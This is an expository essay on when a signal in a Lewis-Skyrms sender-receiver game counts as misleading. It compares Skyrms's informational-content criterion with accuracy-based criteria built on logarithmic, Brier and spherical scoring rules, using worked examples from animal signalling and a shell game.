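# When a signal in a sender-receiver game counts as misleading

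## The sender-receiver game and what "misleading" has to capture

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication between two parties. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and then acts. How well each of them does depends on the receiver's act and the state of the world. Philosophers, biologists and economists have used such models to study animal alarm calls, honesty in advertising and the beginnings of language. They also use them to study failures of communication, including misleading signals, which lead the receiver away from the truth. Hardly anyone who works with the model doubts that such signals exist, but researchers disagree about what makes a signal misleading, and their definitions conflict even in games with three possible states and two or three signals.

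### States, signals and acts

The philosopher David Lewis set out the game in *Convention* (1969), a book on how signs can have agreed meanings. His example was a code from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern in the tower if the British army came by land and two if it came by sea. Paul Revere was to watch for the lanterns and prepare the defence for that route.

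In each round of the game, chance determines the state of the world (S1, S2 and so on), and each state has a fixed probability, called its prior. The sender sees the state and sends a signal (M1, M2 and so on). The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act (A1, A2 and so on). The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. In the games below, signals affect payoffs only through the receiver's choice of act.

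The sender's strategy gives the probability of each signal in each state, and the receiver's gives the probability of each act after each signal. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez writes both as tables of conditional probabilities. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of each act in each state. A strategy is pure if all its probabilities are 0 or 1, and mixed otherwise.

Signals have no meaning apart from these strategies. One lantern for the sea and two for the land would have served Boston just as well, provided that the sexton and Revere both made the switch. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, takes this symmetry to be what makes meaning in the model purely conventional. So to find out what a signal indicates about the world, one has to look at how the sender uses it. The tool for this is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

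P(Si | Mj) = P(Mj | Si) × P(Si) / [P(Mj | S1) × P(S1) + P(Mj | S2) × P(S2) + …]

The quantity on the left is the posterior, the probability of state Si given signal Mj. It is the fraction of the times the sender sends Mj that Si obtains. If the sexton had hung one lantern every night regardless of what he saw, each posterior would have equaled its prior, and the lantern would have carried no information.

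Writers often say that a signal "changes" or "moves" the probabilities. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, caution that this means only that a state's probability given the signal differs from its probability without it, not that the signal causally influences the state. The receiver also need not hold opinions that match these probabilities. Fallis and Lewis (Peter, not David), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, describe them as the probabilities from the receiver's standpoint. The sender has seen the state, so from its standpoint every probability is already 0 or 1.

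The receiver's strategy is a best response if, after each signal, it picks an act with the highest expected payoff under the posterior. The sender's and receiver's strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The equilibrium is strict if either party would be worse off after such a change.

### From rational players to evolution

Lewis built a good deal into the model. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, recount, the players choose rationally, they share common knowledge of their situation, and they have common interests: the sexton and Revere both want to defeat the British, and they agree on what to do in each case. In a book of 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped the rational choice and the common knowledge, and showed that natural selection can produce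 the same signalling. His simplest model of evolution is an equation called the replicator dynamics,

dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U],

where p(A) is the share of the population that uses strategy A, U(A) is the average payoff of that strategy, and U is the average payoff in the whole population. Strategies that do better than average spread and the others dwindle.

Trial-and-error learning works in much the same way. In one model, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls whose colours stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls whose colours stand for acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what its colour prescribes. After a success, each adds another ball of the same colour to that urn. In the simplest game, with two equally probable states, two signals and two acts, Skyrms reports a proof that this procedure leads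 to perfect signalling with probability one. The players need no beliefs or intentions, and Skyrms means the model to cover signalling "where no plausible account of mental life is available", including in bacteria. A payoff in such a model is whatever makes a behaviour more frequent later.

We can also drop the assumption of common interests, which matters more for misleading signals. A sender who wants what the receiver wants has no motive to lead the receiver astray. If the sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders in every state, informative signalling cannot last, because the receiver would use any information against the sender, and the sender could exploit any receiver that acted on the signals (Godfrey-Smith 2012, *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*). Between these extremes, interests can partly overlap in many ways.

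### The three-state game

A game from Skyrms's *Signals*, in which the sender's and receiver's interests are partly opposed, has become the standard test case, and most later papers on the subject argue over it. The three states are equally probable. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

| | A1 (dry land) | A2 (water) | A3 (beach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (terrestrial) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
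| S2 (amphibious) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S3 (aquatic) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The labels come from a story Fallis and Lewis use to make the numbers easier to remember. The senders are females of a simple animal species, and the receivers are males. A female is terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, and the male, who cannot tell which, chooses where to mate. Terrestrial females can mate on dry land or on the beach, amphibious females on the beach or in the water, and aquatic females only in the water. When the female is aquatic, both prefer the water. Otherwise their preferences conflict. She does much better on the beach (10 against 2), while he does somewhat better on dry land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one (10 against 8).

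Without a signal, the male's best choice is the water. It gives him 0 with a terrestrial female and 10 with each of the other two types, an average of 6.7, compared with 5.3 for the beach and 3.3 for dry land.

Now suppose that the females send M1 in S1 and S2, and M2 in S3. This is called the pooling system because one signal covers two states. The overall probability of M1 is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, so by Bayes's rule the posterior of S1 given M1 is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The posterior of S2 is also 1/2, and that of S3 is zero. After M1, the male's expected payoff is 5 for dry land, 5 for water and 8 for the beach, so he goes to the beach. After M2, he knows that the female is aquatic and goes to the water.

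In the mixing system, terrestrial females send M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always send M3. This could mean that each terrestrial female varies her signal from one encounter to the next, or that 7/9 of them always send M1 and the rest always send M2. The probability of M1 is (1/3 × 7/9) + (1/3 × 2/9) = 1/3, so after M1 the posterior probability of S1 is (7/27)/(1/3) = 7/9 and that of S2 is 2/9. Dry land is then worth 7.8 to the male, and the beach is still worth 8.

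| System and signal | Posterior of S1, S2, S3 | Receiver's expected payoff from A1, A2, A3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.3, 6.7, 5.3 | A2 |
| Pooling, M1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5, 5, 8 | A3 |
| Pooling, M2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 0 | A2 |
| Mixing, M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 7.8, 2.2, 8 | A3 |
| Mixing, M2 | 2/9, 7/9, 0 | 2.2, 7.8, 8 | A3 |
| Mixing, M3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 0 | A2 |

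The male's expected payoff from dry land is 10 times the probability of S1, so he would abandon the beach once that probability passed 4/5. The fraction 7/9 is just below this threshold. Up to the threshold, the females can reveal a lot about their type without changing what he does.

Both systems are equilibria. The male is already making his best response to every signal, and the female gets 10 in every state, which is her highest payoff in the table. Neither equilibrium has to be strict. In the mixing system, for example, a terrestrial female does equally well with M1 and M2 because both take her to the beach.

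In a third equilibrium, the females have just three signals and use a different one for each type. The male chooses dry land for the first type and water for the other two. He gets 10 every time, and she averages only 4.7. She still cannot gain by switching signals on her own, because none of the three would bring him to the beach. Under the pooling and mixing systems, the male gets 2 less than this whenever the female is not aquatic, but he still averages 8.7, compared with 6.7 when there is no signalling.

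In each state, the male also performs the same act under both systems, and both parties receive the same payoffs. Only the posteriors differ. A definition of misleading based only on acts and payoffs must therefore treat the two systems alike, while one that uses probabilities may distinguish them.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The debate distinguishes three things that everyday speech conflates. In the ordinary sense, a lie is a false statement, though philosophers usually emphasize what the speaker believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a liar makes a statement they believe to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. Such a statement can turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He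 is convinced that the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without misleading them about where the man is.

A speaker can also mislead without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers, truthfully, that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that they have not met, Mary has misled him with a true statement. She has also deceived him, because she meant him to draw that conclusion. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intended cases and "mislead" for accidental ones too. If someone announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", thinking of David Lewis, and a friend expects C. S. Lewis, the speaker has misled the friend but has not, in this usage,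 deceived them.

Lying is the hardest of the three to find in a sender-receiver game, because a lie requires a statement whose meaning can fail to match the facts. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, discuss predatory fireflies that imitate the mating flash of another species, lure its males and eat them. They observe that if the flash means only what it correlates with, it means something like "receptive female or hungry predator" and is never false. Calling a signal false therefore requires some account of its content beyond the posteriors, while calling it misleading does not obviously require one.

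Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis find this definition too narrow. It leaves out most of the animal kingdom. Many insects have evolved an appearance that misleads predators or prey, but an insect has no intentions about what another animal will believe. The definition also assumes that a signal produces outright belief, when many signals only shift probabilities. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it may raise enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Similarly, when an amphibious female in the mixing system sends M1, the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 7/9, and whether that amounts to a false belief depends on how high a probability belief requires.

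Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue against keeping the traditional definition for people and finding another word for insects, partly because nobody can say which side some animals fall on. For example, subordinate capuchin monkeys give alarm calls when no predator is near and take the food that the others leave behind, but it is hard to establish whether they intend to fool anyone.

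If a definition of deception can't appeal to intention, it needs another way to distinguish deception from error. A monkey that calls because it wrongly takes a predator to be near misleads its group without deceiving it. The usual substitute for intention is benefit to the sender, so that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that the sender benefits from sending. Fallis and Lewis reason that selection or learning reinforces behaviour that benefits the sender, so it is no accident when the receiver goes wrong. Some definitions, including Skyrms's, also require that the receiver be made worse off. Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit condition, since people tell white lies that leave themselves worse off, and an animal could in principle give a misleading alarm that endangers itself and saves its relatives. They require instead that misinforming be the function of the deceptive trait.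 Fallis and Lewis reply that the sender's genes still benefit when its relatives are saved. Both sides need a separate account of how a signal misleads or misinforms, which is the question here.

Whether a signal misleads depends on the state in which it is sent and the strategies in force, so the same signal may mislead in one state and not in another. Suppose M1 is sent when the female is amphibious (S2). In the pooling system, M1 raises the probability of S2, the true state, from 1/3 to 1/2, and raises the probability of S1, a false state, by the same amount. In the mixing system, it lowers the probability of S2 from 1/3 to 2/9 and raises that of S1 to 7/9. Skyrms counts M1 as misleading in both systems because he requires only that a signal move one probability in the wrong direction.

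## Skyrms's criterion: any probability moved the wrong way

In the published version of *Signals* (2010), in a passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it moves the probability of a state "in the wrong direction". A signal does this if it either lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one.

The criterion goes with a formula for what a signal conveys. For each state, divide the posterior by the prior and take the logarithm to base 2:

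log2 [P(Si | Mj) / P(Si)]

The result is positive if the signal raises the probability of the state, negative if the signal lowers it, and zero if the probability doesn't change. Doubling a probability gives 1 and halving it gives −1. If the signal rules the state out, Skyrms enters minus infinity. The list of these numbers, one for each state, is the signal's informational content vector.

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, illustrates the vector with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The four states are a nearby eagle, a nearby leopard, a nearby snake, and none of these. One possible call has the vector ⟨1.0, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩. If the four states were equally probable before the call, their probabilities after it are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If a monkey gives this call on seeing an eagle, the call doubles the probability of an eagle, but it misleads by Skyrms's criterion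 because the entry for the leopard is also positive.

Whether a signal misleads depends only on the signs of its entries. It misleads if the true state has a negative entry or if any false state has a positive one. Since the posteriors must add up to 1, a signal that lowers one state's probability must raise another's, so every informative signal has at least one positive entry. An informative signal therefore avoids misleading only if the true state is the only one with a positive entry. A signal with two positive entries, such as the monkey's call, misleads whatever the true state is.

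Because probabilities sum to one, a signal that lowers the probability of the true state must raise the probability of some false state, as Artiga and Paternotte note. Skyrms's criterion therefore reduces to one condition: a signal is misleading if it raises the probability of any false state.

### The case for the criterion

The criterion requires only the priors and the sender's strategy. It doesn't depend on what the sender intends, what the receiver believes, or whether the signal has a meaning that could be false. This suits Skyrms's aim of covering signallers without minds, such as bacteria. Skyrms, as Birch explains, identifies the probabilities with relative frequencies in a population. An observer could therefore, in principle, work out the vector by counting how often each signal accompanies each state. Birch adds that the identification is more doubtful for finite populations than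 for the infinite ones in Skyrms's models.

The receiver's behaviour does not affect a signal's informational content either. Shea and colleagues point out that the content would be the same if the receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act. The sender and receiver also don't have to be in equilibrium. This is useful for studying deception, which may be most effective when it is new and receivers have not yet adjusted to it.

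When there are only two states, the criterion also gives the expected verdict. The false state can gain only the probability that the true state loses, so the two ways of misleading always occur together. The slides of *Deception and Damage* (2023), which treat deception as inducing bad beliefs, describe two states as the easy case because the probability of the true state is enough to rank all possible beliefs from worst to best.

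In an example from Fallis and Lewis, half the females are terrestrial (S1) and half are amphibious (S2). Terrestrial females send M1 three-quarters of the time and M3 otherwise. Amphibious females send M1 three-eighths of the time, M2 three-eighths of the time, and M3 a quarter of the time.

| Signal | Posterior of S1, S2 | Content vector | Misleads in |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2/3, 1/3 | ⟨0.42, −0.58⟩ | S2 |
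| M2 | 0, 1 | ⟨−∞, 1⟩ | neither state |
| M3 | 1/2, 1/2 | ⟨0, 0⟩ | neither state |

An amphibious female who sends M1 raises the male's probability that she is terrestrial. Fallis and Lewis reject Skyrms's criterion but agree that she misleads him.

### The pooling and mixing systems

The disagreement starts when a game has three states. In the pooling system of the three-state game, the vector of M1 is ⟨0.58, 0.58, −∞⟩, because M1 raises the probabilities of S1 and S2 from 1/3 to 1/2 and rules out S3. Whichever of S1 and S2 is the actual state, M1 raises the probability of the other, so by Skyrms's criterion it misleads whether an amphibious or a terrestrial female sends it. The females therefore mislead the males in two-thirds of their encounters.

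In the mixing system, M1 has the vector ⟨1.22, −0.58, −∞⟩. A terrestrial female who sends M1 does not mislead, because only her state has a positive entry. Signals mislead in two cases, when a terrestrial female sends M2 and when an amphibious female sends M1. These cases make up 2/9 of the encounters with these two types, or about 15 per cent of all encounters.

By this count, pooling misleads more than four times as often as mixing. Yet no female sends a signal that favours another type over her own under pooling, while some do under mixing. Skyrms calls the pooling signals half-truths. Fallis argued in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that such signals merely leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been.

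### The shell game and the two sequences

Fallis and Lewis test the criterion on a case in which nobody seems to be misled. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third cup and find no ball, so your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). You have ruled out one cup, which is progress wherever the ball is. But if the ball is under the first cup, your probability for a false state, that it is under the second, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so by Skyrms's criterion looking under the third cup has misled you.

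M1 produces exactly the same shift in the pooling system. Skyrms's criterion depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot separate the two cases. Anyone who denies that the empty cup misleads must also deny that M1 does, or find a difference between them other than in the probabilities of the states.

The trouble extends to any inquiry that works by elimination. In an example from Lewis and Fallis's *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, the murderer is Tom, Dick or Harry, and in fact Tom did it. Evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on the other two raises the probability that Dick is guilty, but it raises the probability that Tom is guilty in the same proportion. If a detective starts with ten equally likely suspects and clears the nine innocent ones one by one, each of the first eight clearances raises the probability of guilt for the innocent suspects still on the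 list. By Skyrms's criterion, all eight mislead the detective, even though the ninth clearance leaves only the murderer.

Fallis and Lewis also describe an odd sequence. Let S1 be the true state, and start again from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the sender always sends a certain signal in S1 and S2, but only half the time in S3. The signal moves the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), which is misleading because the probability of S2 has gone up. If further evidence then returns the probabilities to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that is misleading too, because the probability of S3 has gone up from 1/5 to 1/3.

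Fallis and Lewis grant that this reversal is not a contradiction, only "a very strange implication". But it does rule out one natural reading of the criterion, that misleading the receiver means taking them further from the truth, because a step and its exact reversal cannot both do that.

In the other sequence, the probabilities again move to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and then a different signal arrives. The sender always sends this signal in S1 and S3, but only half the time in S2, so the probabilities become (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The signal is misleading by Skyrms's criterion because it raises the probability of S3, a false state, from 1/5 to 1/4. Together, though, the two signals raise the probability of the true state, S1, from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower that of each false state from 1/3 to 1/4, so their combined effect is not misleading by the same criterion.

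It is not always absurd for two misleading pieces of evidence to add up to an improvement. Fallis and Lewis observe that this usually happens when the second piece would mislead someone who had it alone, but not someone who already has the first. In this case, however, the later signal counts as misleading even for a receiver who already has the earlier one.

### Dropping the condition on false states

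The table shows all of these shifts. S1 is the true state throughout, which in the shell game means the ball is under the first cup.

| Shift | Probability of S1 | False state that gains | Misleads, by Skyrms's criterion | Misleads, if only the true state counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell game: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0) | rises | S2 | yes | no |
| Outward: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | rises | S2 | yes | no |
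| Back again: (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | falls | S3 | yes | yes |
| Onward: (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | rises | S3 | yes | no |
| Outward and onward combined: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | rises | none | no | no |

Every objectionable verdict comes from the condition on false states. Without that condition, a signal misleads if and only if it lowers the probability of the true state, which means the true state's entry in the vector is negative. The empty cup then no longer misleads, and in the reversal only the return misleads.

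The two-step problem cannot recur in any other example, because the logarithms of successive shifts add. The true state's entry is 0.26 for the outward shift and 0.32 for the onward one, and their sum, 0.58, is its entry for the combined shift. Two negative entries always have a negative sum, so two misleading signals always combine into a misleading one.

Fallis and Lewis remark that this simpler criterion would have suited Skyrms, because it follows from the measure of information he uses. In the three-state game, no signal in the pooling system counts as misleading under this criterion. In the mixing system, it classifies signals as before, because the true state loses probability whenever a false state gains it.

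### Information and misinformation in one signal

A defender of Skyrms can reply that the counterexamples treat "misleading" as a judgment of the whole signal, when the criterion was meant to pick out one component of it. As Godfrey-Smith describes Skyrms's framework, a signal carries accurate information if it raises the probability of the true state or lowers that of a false one, and misinformation if it does the opposite, and many signals do both. When an amphibious female in the pooling system sends M1, she gives the male accurate information about S2 and S3 but misinformation about S1.

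The criterion's verdict on the shell game then looks less absurd. Suppose the ball is under the first cup, and someone offers you a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the ball is under the second. Before you lift the third cup and find it empty, the ticket is worth 33 cents to you, so you refuse it. Afterwards it is worth 50 cents, so you buy it and lose your money. Your belief about the second cup has become less accurate, even though you know more about the ball's location overall.

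It makes sense to say that a signal misleads about a particular state, but it is much harder to turn this into a yes-or-no criterion for signals. If a signal is misleading whenever it carries some misinformation, almost all communication is misleading. Shea and colleagues discuss a "bottleneck" game in which the sender and receiver have identical payoffs, but there are three states and only two signals. The players' best code uses M1 for both S1 and S2, and M2 for S3. By Skyrms's criterion, M1 misleads every time it is sent, even though the sender has no reason to mislead the receiver.

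The sender can avoid ever misleading the receiver only by using signals that carry no information. An informative signal escapes the criterion in at most one state, so with two signals there is always a third state in which the sender misleads the receiver whichever signal it sends.

The defender might answer that Skyrms counts misinformation as deception only if the sender benefits from it at the receiver's expense. The bottleneck game then involves no deception, because the sender gains nothing from the receiver's ignorance. But this requirement doesn't narrow the account of misleading. It is also met in the pooling system, where an amphibious female does better, and the male worse, than if he knew her type, so whether she deceives him depends entirely on whether M1 misleads.

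A bolder defence is to accept that misleading signals are everywhere. Pruss (2019) calls evidence misleading with respect to a hypothesis if it lowers the probability of a true hypothesis or raises that of a false one, and proves that all evidence that leaves anything uncertain is misleading with respect to some hypothesis. Even the combined shift to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) is an example. Suppose a single signal, M, produces this shift, and the sender always sends M in S1 and half the time in each of the other states, so that the overall probability of M is 2/3. Now consider the hypothesis that either the sender did not send M or the state is S1. It is true, because the state is S1, but M lowers its probability from 2/3 to 1/2. Pruss concludes that misleading evidence is a normal part of reasoning with incomplete information, and not a bad thing. This position is consistent, but under it the word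 "misleading" no longer distinguishes a false alarm from an honest report that leaves something open.

Skyrms's criterion avoids this result only because it applies to a fixed list of states and to no other hypotheses, so its verdicts depend on how one draws up the list. The outward shift to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) misleads if the list distinguishes S2 from S3. If the list contains only "S1" and "not S1", the same signal moves the probabilities from (1/3, 2/3) to (2/5, 3/5) and is a plain improvement. Birch notes that identifying the relevant states can be a serious challenge outside simple models. A criterion based only on the true state also has this problem, since one can divide the true state more finely, but its verdicts do not change with the number of distinctions one draws among states that did not occur.

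The condition on false states still seems to be needed in some cases. When a predatory firefly imitates the mating flash of another species, the flash may raise the probabilities of a predator and of a mate in the same proportion. Artiga and Paternotte cite the rise in the false state, a mate, to explain why Skyrms's account classes the flash as deceptive. That explanation is unavailable if only the true state counts. A lopsided shift raises a similar doubt. Suppose that S1 is true and a signal moves the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.34, 0.66, 0). The probability of S1 rises by less than one percentage point, while that of S2, a false state, almost doubles and is now the highest. If only the true state counts, the signal does not mislead. Reaching any other verdict without going back to Skyrms's criterion requires weighing the small gain in S1 and the elimination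 of S3 against the large rise in S2, using a measure of how inaccurate a whole set of probabilities is.

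## The accuracy criterion: probabilities moved further from the truth

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a misleading signal moves probabilities in the wrong direction, but they hold that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the probabilities of the states, taken as a whole, less accurate. A signal can therefore make a false state more probable without misleading anyone, as long as the probabilities as a whole move closer to the truth.

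This criterion requires an inaccuracy measure, a formula that gives a set of probabilities a numerical score based on the true state. The score is zero when the true state has probability 1, and higher scores mean less accurate probabilities. Any such formula rules out the two odd sequences that Skyrms's criterion allows. Because each set of probabilities has only one score for a given true state, a shift that raises the score must lower it when reversed, and two successive shifts that each raise the score must also raise it overall. But epistemologists have not agreed on a formula, and some signals count as misleading under one formula but not another.

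### Three measures of inaccuracy

Mathematicians and statisticians devised formulas of this kind to grade probability forecasts. The discussion focuses mainly on three of them. Let p be the probability of the true state.

- The logarithmic measure is −log2 p.
- The Brier measure is (1 − p)² plus the square of each false state's probability.
- The spherical measure is 1 − p/√Q, where Q is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, including p.

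If S2 is true and the probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the scores on the three measures are 1, 0.38 and 0.19. Scores on different measures can't be meaningfully compared. The accuracy criterion depends on whether a signal raises or lowers the score on a given measure.

The Brier measure is the squared distance between the list of probabilities and the list that represents the truth, here (0, 1, 0). The spherical measure depends on the angle between these two lists when they are drawn as arrows from the same point, since p/√Q is the cosine of that angle. Both measures therefore depend on how probability is spread over the false states, while the logarithmic measure depends only on the true state's probability.

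All three measures are strictly proper, which means that people who calculate expected inaccuracy using their own probabilities will always find that those probabilities do better than any others. A simpler formula, such as 1 − p, can fail this test. If someone gives S1 a probability of 0.6 and S2 a probability of 0.4, their expected inaccuracy under this formula is (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.48. Becoming certain of S1 would lower it to 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so they would have a reason to jump to certainty without any new evidence. Strict propriety also ensures that a receiver who follows Bayes's rule never expects to lose accuracy, though a particular signal may make the probabilities less accurate.

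### From Skyrms's distance to the logarithmic measure

Skyrms measures the quantity of information in a signal by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is the average of the entries in the signal's content vector, weighted by the posteriors:

P(S1 | Mj) × log2 [P(S1 | Mj) / P(S1)] + P(S2 | Mj) × log2 [P(S2 | Mj) / P(S2)] + …

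The amount of information a signal carries can't show whether the signal misleads, because it is the same whichever state is true. In the mixing system, M1 carries 0.82 bits whether a terrestrial or an amphibious female sends it.

Godfrey-Smith used the same distance to measure from the truth to the posterior instead of from the posterior to the prior. He treats the posteriors as the signal's content, and that content as an estimate of the truth. If S2 is true, the truth is the list (0, 1, 0). The false states have zero weight in the average, so only the true state contributes. Its contribution is log2 (1/p), where p is its posterior probability, and this equals −log2 p, the logarithmic measure. If a signal leaves the probabilities at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), they are one bit away from the truth.

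To see what a signal does to this measure, subtract the inaccuracy after the signal from the inaccuracy before it. If Si is the true state, the difference is

−log2 P(Si) − [−log2 P(Si | Mj)] = log2 [P(Si | Mj) / P(Si)],

which is the true state's entry in Skyrms's vector. So the criterion that counts only the true state, under which a signal misleads when this entry is negative, is also the logarithmic version of the accuracy criterion.

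### The three-state game

Suppose that the female is amphibious, so that S2 is true, and that the three types are equally common.

| Signal | Probabilities of S1, S2, S3 | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Pooling, M1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Mixing, M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 2.17 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| Mixing, M2 | 2/9, 7/9, 0 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

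On every measure, M1 makes the male's probabilities more accurate under pooling and less accurate under mixing. In the mixing system, the same signals are therefore misleading by the accuracy criterion as by Skyrms's. In the pooling system, no signals are misleading by the accuracy criterion, whereas by Skyrms's they are misleading in two-thirds of encounters. Fallis and Lewis accept that, by the same reasoning, a predatory firefly's flash is not misleading once its prey allow for mimics.

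The verdict on pooling does not depend on these three formulas. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park proves that if a signal rules out a false state and leaves the remaining states equally probable, as they were before, accuracy improves on every strictly proper measure. Strict propriety means that, judged from the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0), those probabilities have a lower expected inaccuracy than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This expectation is an average over S1 and S2. Each set of probabilities treats S1 and S2 alike, so its inaccuracy is the same whichever of them is true. The inaccuracy is therefore lower in both states.

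Fallis and Lewis's argument about M1 in the mixing system is also meant to hold on any reasonable measure. It uses an intermediate set of probabilities, (2/3, 1/3, 0).

The posterior, (7/9, 2/9, 0), is less accurate than the intermediate set. It gives less probability to the true state, S2, and more to S1, which is false. Both sets give S3 zero.

The intermediate set and the prior, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), both give the true state 1/3 and the false states 2/3 in total. They differ only in how they divide the 2/3. Some philosophers think this division doesn't affect accuracy, which would make the two sets equally accurate. On the standard measures that take it into account, an even division is better, so the prior is more accurate. Either way, the intermediate set is no more accurate than the prior. The posterior is less accurate than the intermediate set, so M1 misleads.

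The argument depends on the assumption that no false state is closer to the truth than another. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (Dunn 2018) discusses Graham Oddie's view that moving all the false probability onto a false state nearest the truth never makes anyone less accurate. If being terrestrial counted as closer to being amphibious than being aquatic, the move from the prior to (2/3, 1/3, 0) could be an improvement. Oddie proves that no proper measure can satisfy this principle and concludes that the measures are at fault. Dunn rejects the principle instead, arguing that someone who puts all their confidence in one false hypothesis has overcommitted, even if the hypothesis is nearly right.

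### Signals on which the measures disagree

When all states start out equally probable, the prior spreads the probability on the false states as evenly as possible, so any signal that lowers the true state's probability worsens all three scores. But the Brier and spherical scores can worsen even when the true state's probability rises, if the signal puts enough probability on one false state. For example, suppose S1 is true and a signal shifts the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.34, 0.66, 0). The logarithmic score improves slightly, from 1.58 to 1.56, while the Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 0.87 and the spherical score from 0.42 to 0.54.

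Such signals also occur at equilibrium in the three-state game. Suppose that terrestrial females send M1 a fraction x of the time and M2 otherwise, that amphibious females do the reverse, and that aquatic females send M3. In the mixing system x is 7/9, but any value from 1/2 to 4/5 gives an equilibrium, because the male still goes to the beach after M1 and M2. When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability that she is amphibious becomes 1 − x. Whether she misleads the male depends on x and on the measure. The boundaries in this table follow from the three formulas.

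| Value of x | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.577 | does not mislead | does not mislead | does not mislead |
| 0.577 to 0.586 | does not mislead | misleads | does not mislead |
| 0.586 to 0.667 | does not mislead | misleads | misleads |
| 0.667 to 0.8 | misleads | misleads | misleads |

At x = 0.6, for example, M1 moves the probabilities to (0.6, 0.4, 0), which raises the true state's probability from 1/3 to 0.4. The logarithmic score improves from 1.58 to 1.32, but the Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 0.72 and the spherical score from 0.42 to 0.45. Fallis and Lewis point to a large family of equilibria with misleading signals, in which terrestrial females send M1 more than twice as often as amphibious females do. In these equilibria x is above 2/3, and all the measures agree. Fallis and Lewis do not discuss values just below 2/3, where the measures disagree.

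With equal priors, the logarithmic measure classifies the fewest signals as misleading, and the other two measures classify all of those signals as misleading too. When the priors are unequal, this no longer holds, and any one of the three measures can disagree with the other two. S1 is the true state in each of the following shifts.

| Shift | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 2.81 to 2.00, better | 1.102 to 1.125, worse | 0.77 to 0.68, better |
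| (0.40, 0.59, 0.01) to (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) | 1.32 to 1.40, worse | 0.71 to 0.58, better | 0.44 to 0.35, better |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.51 to 0.42, better | 0.140 to 0.125, better | 0.047 to 0.051, worse |

The first shift comes from Lewis and Fallis, who use it to argue against the Brier measure. It can also arise in the three-state game. Suppose that only one female in seven is terrestrial, that the other two types are equally common, and that the females use the pooling system. After M1, the male expects 2.5 from dry land, 7.5 from the water and 8 from the beach, so he still goes to the beach, and the system is still an equilibrium. M1 still only rules out an aquatic female. Yet by the Brier measure, a terrestrial female who sends it misleads him, so whether a pooled signal misleads by that measure depends on how common the sender's type is.

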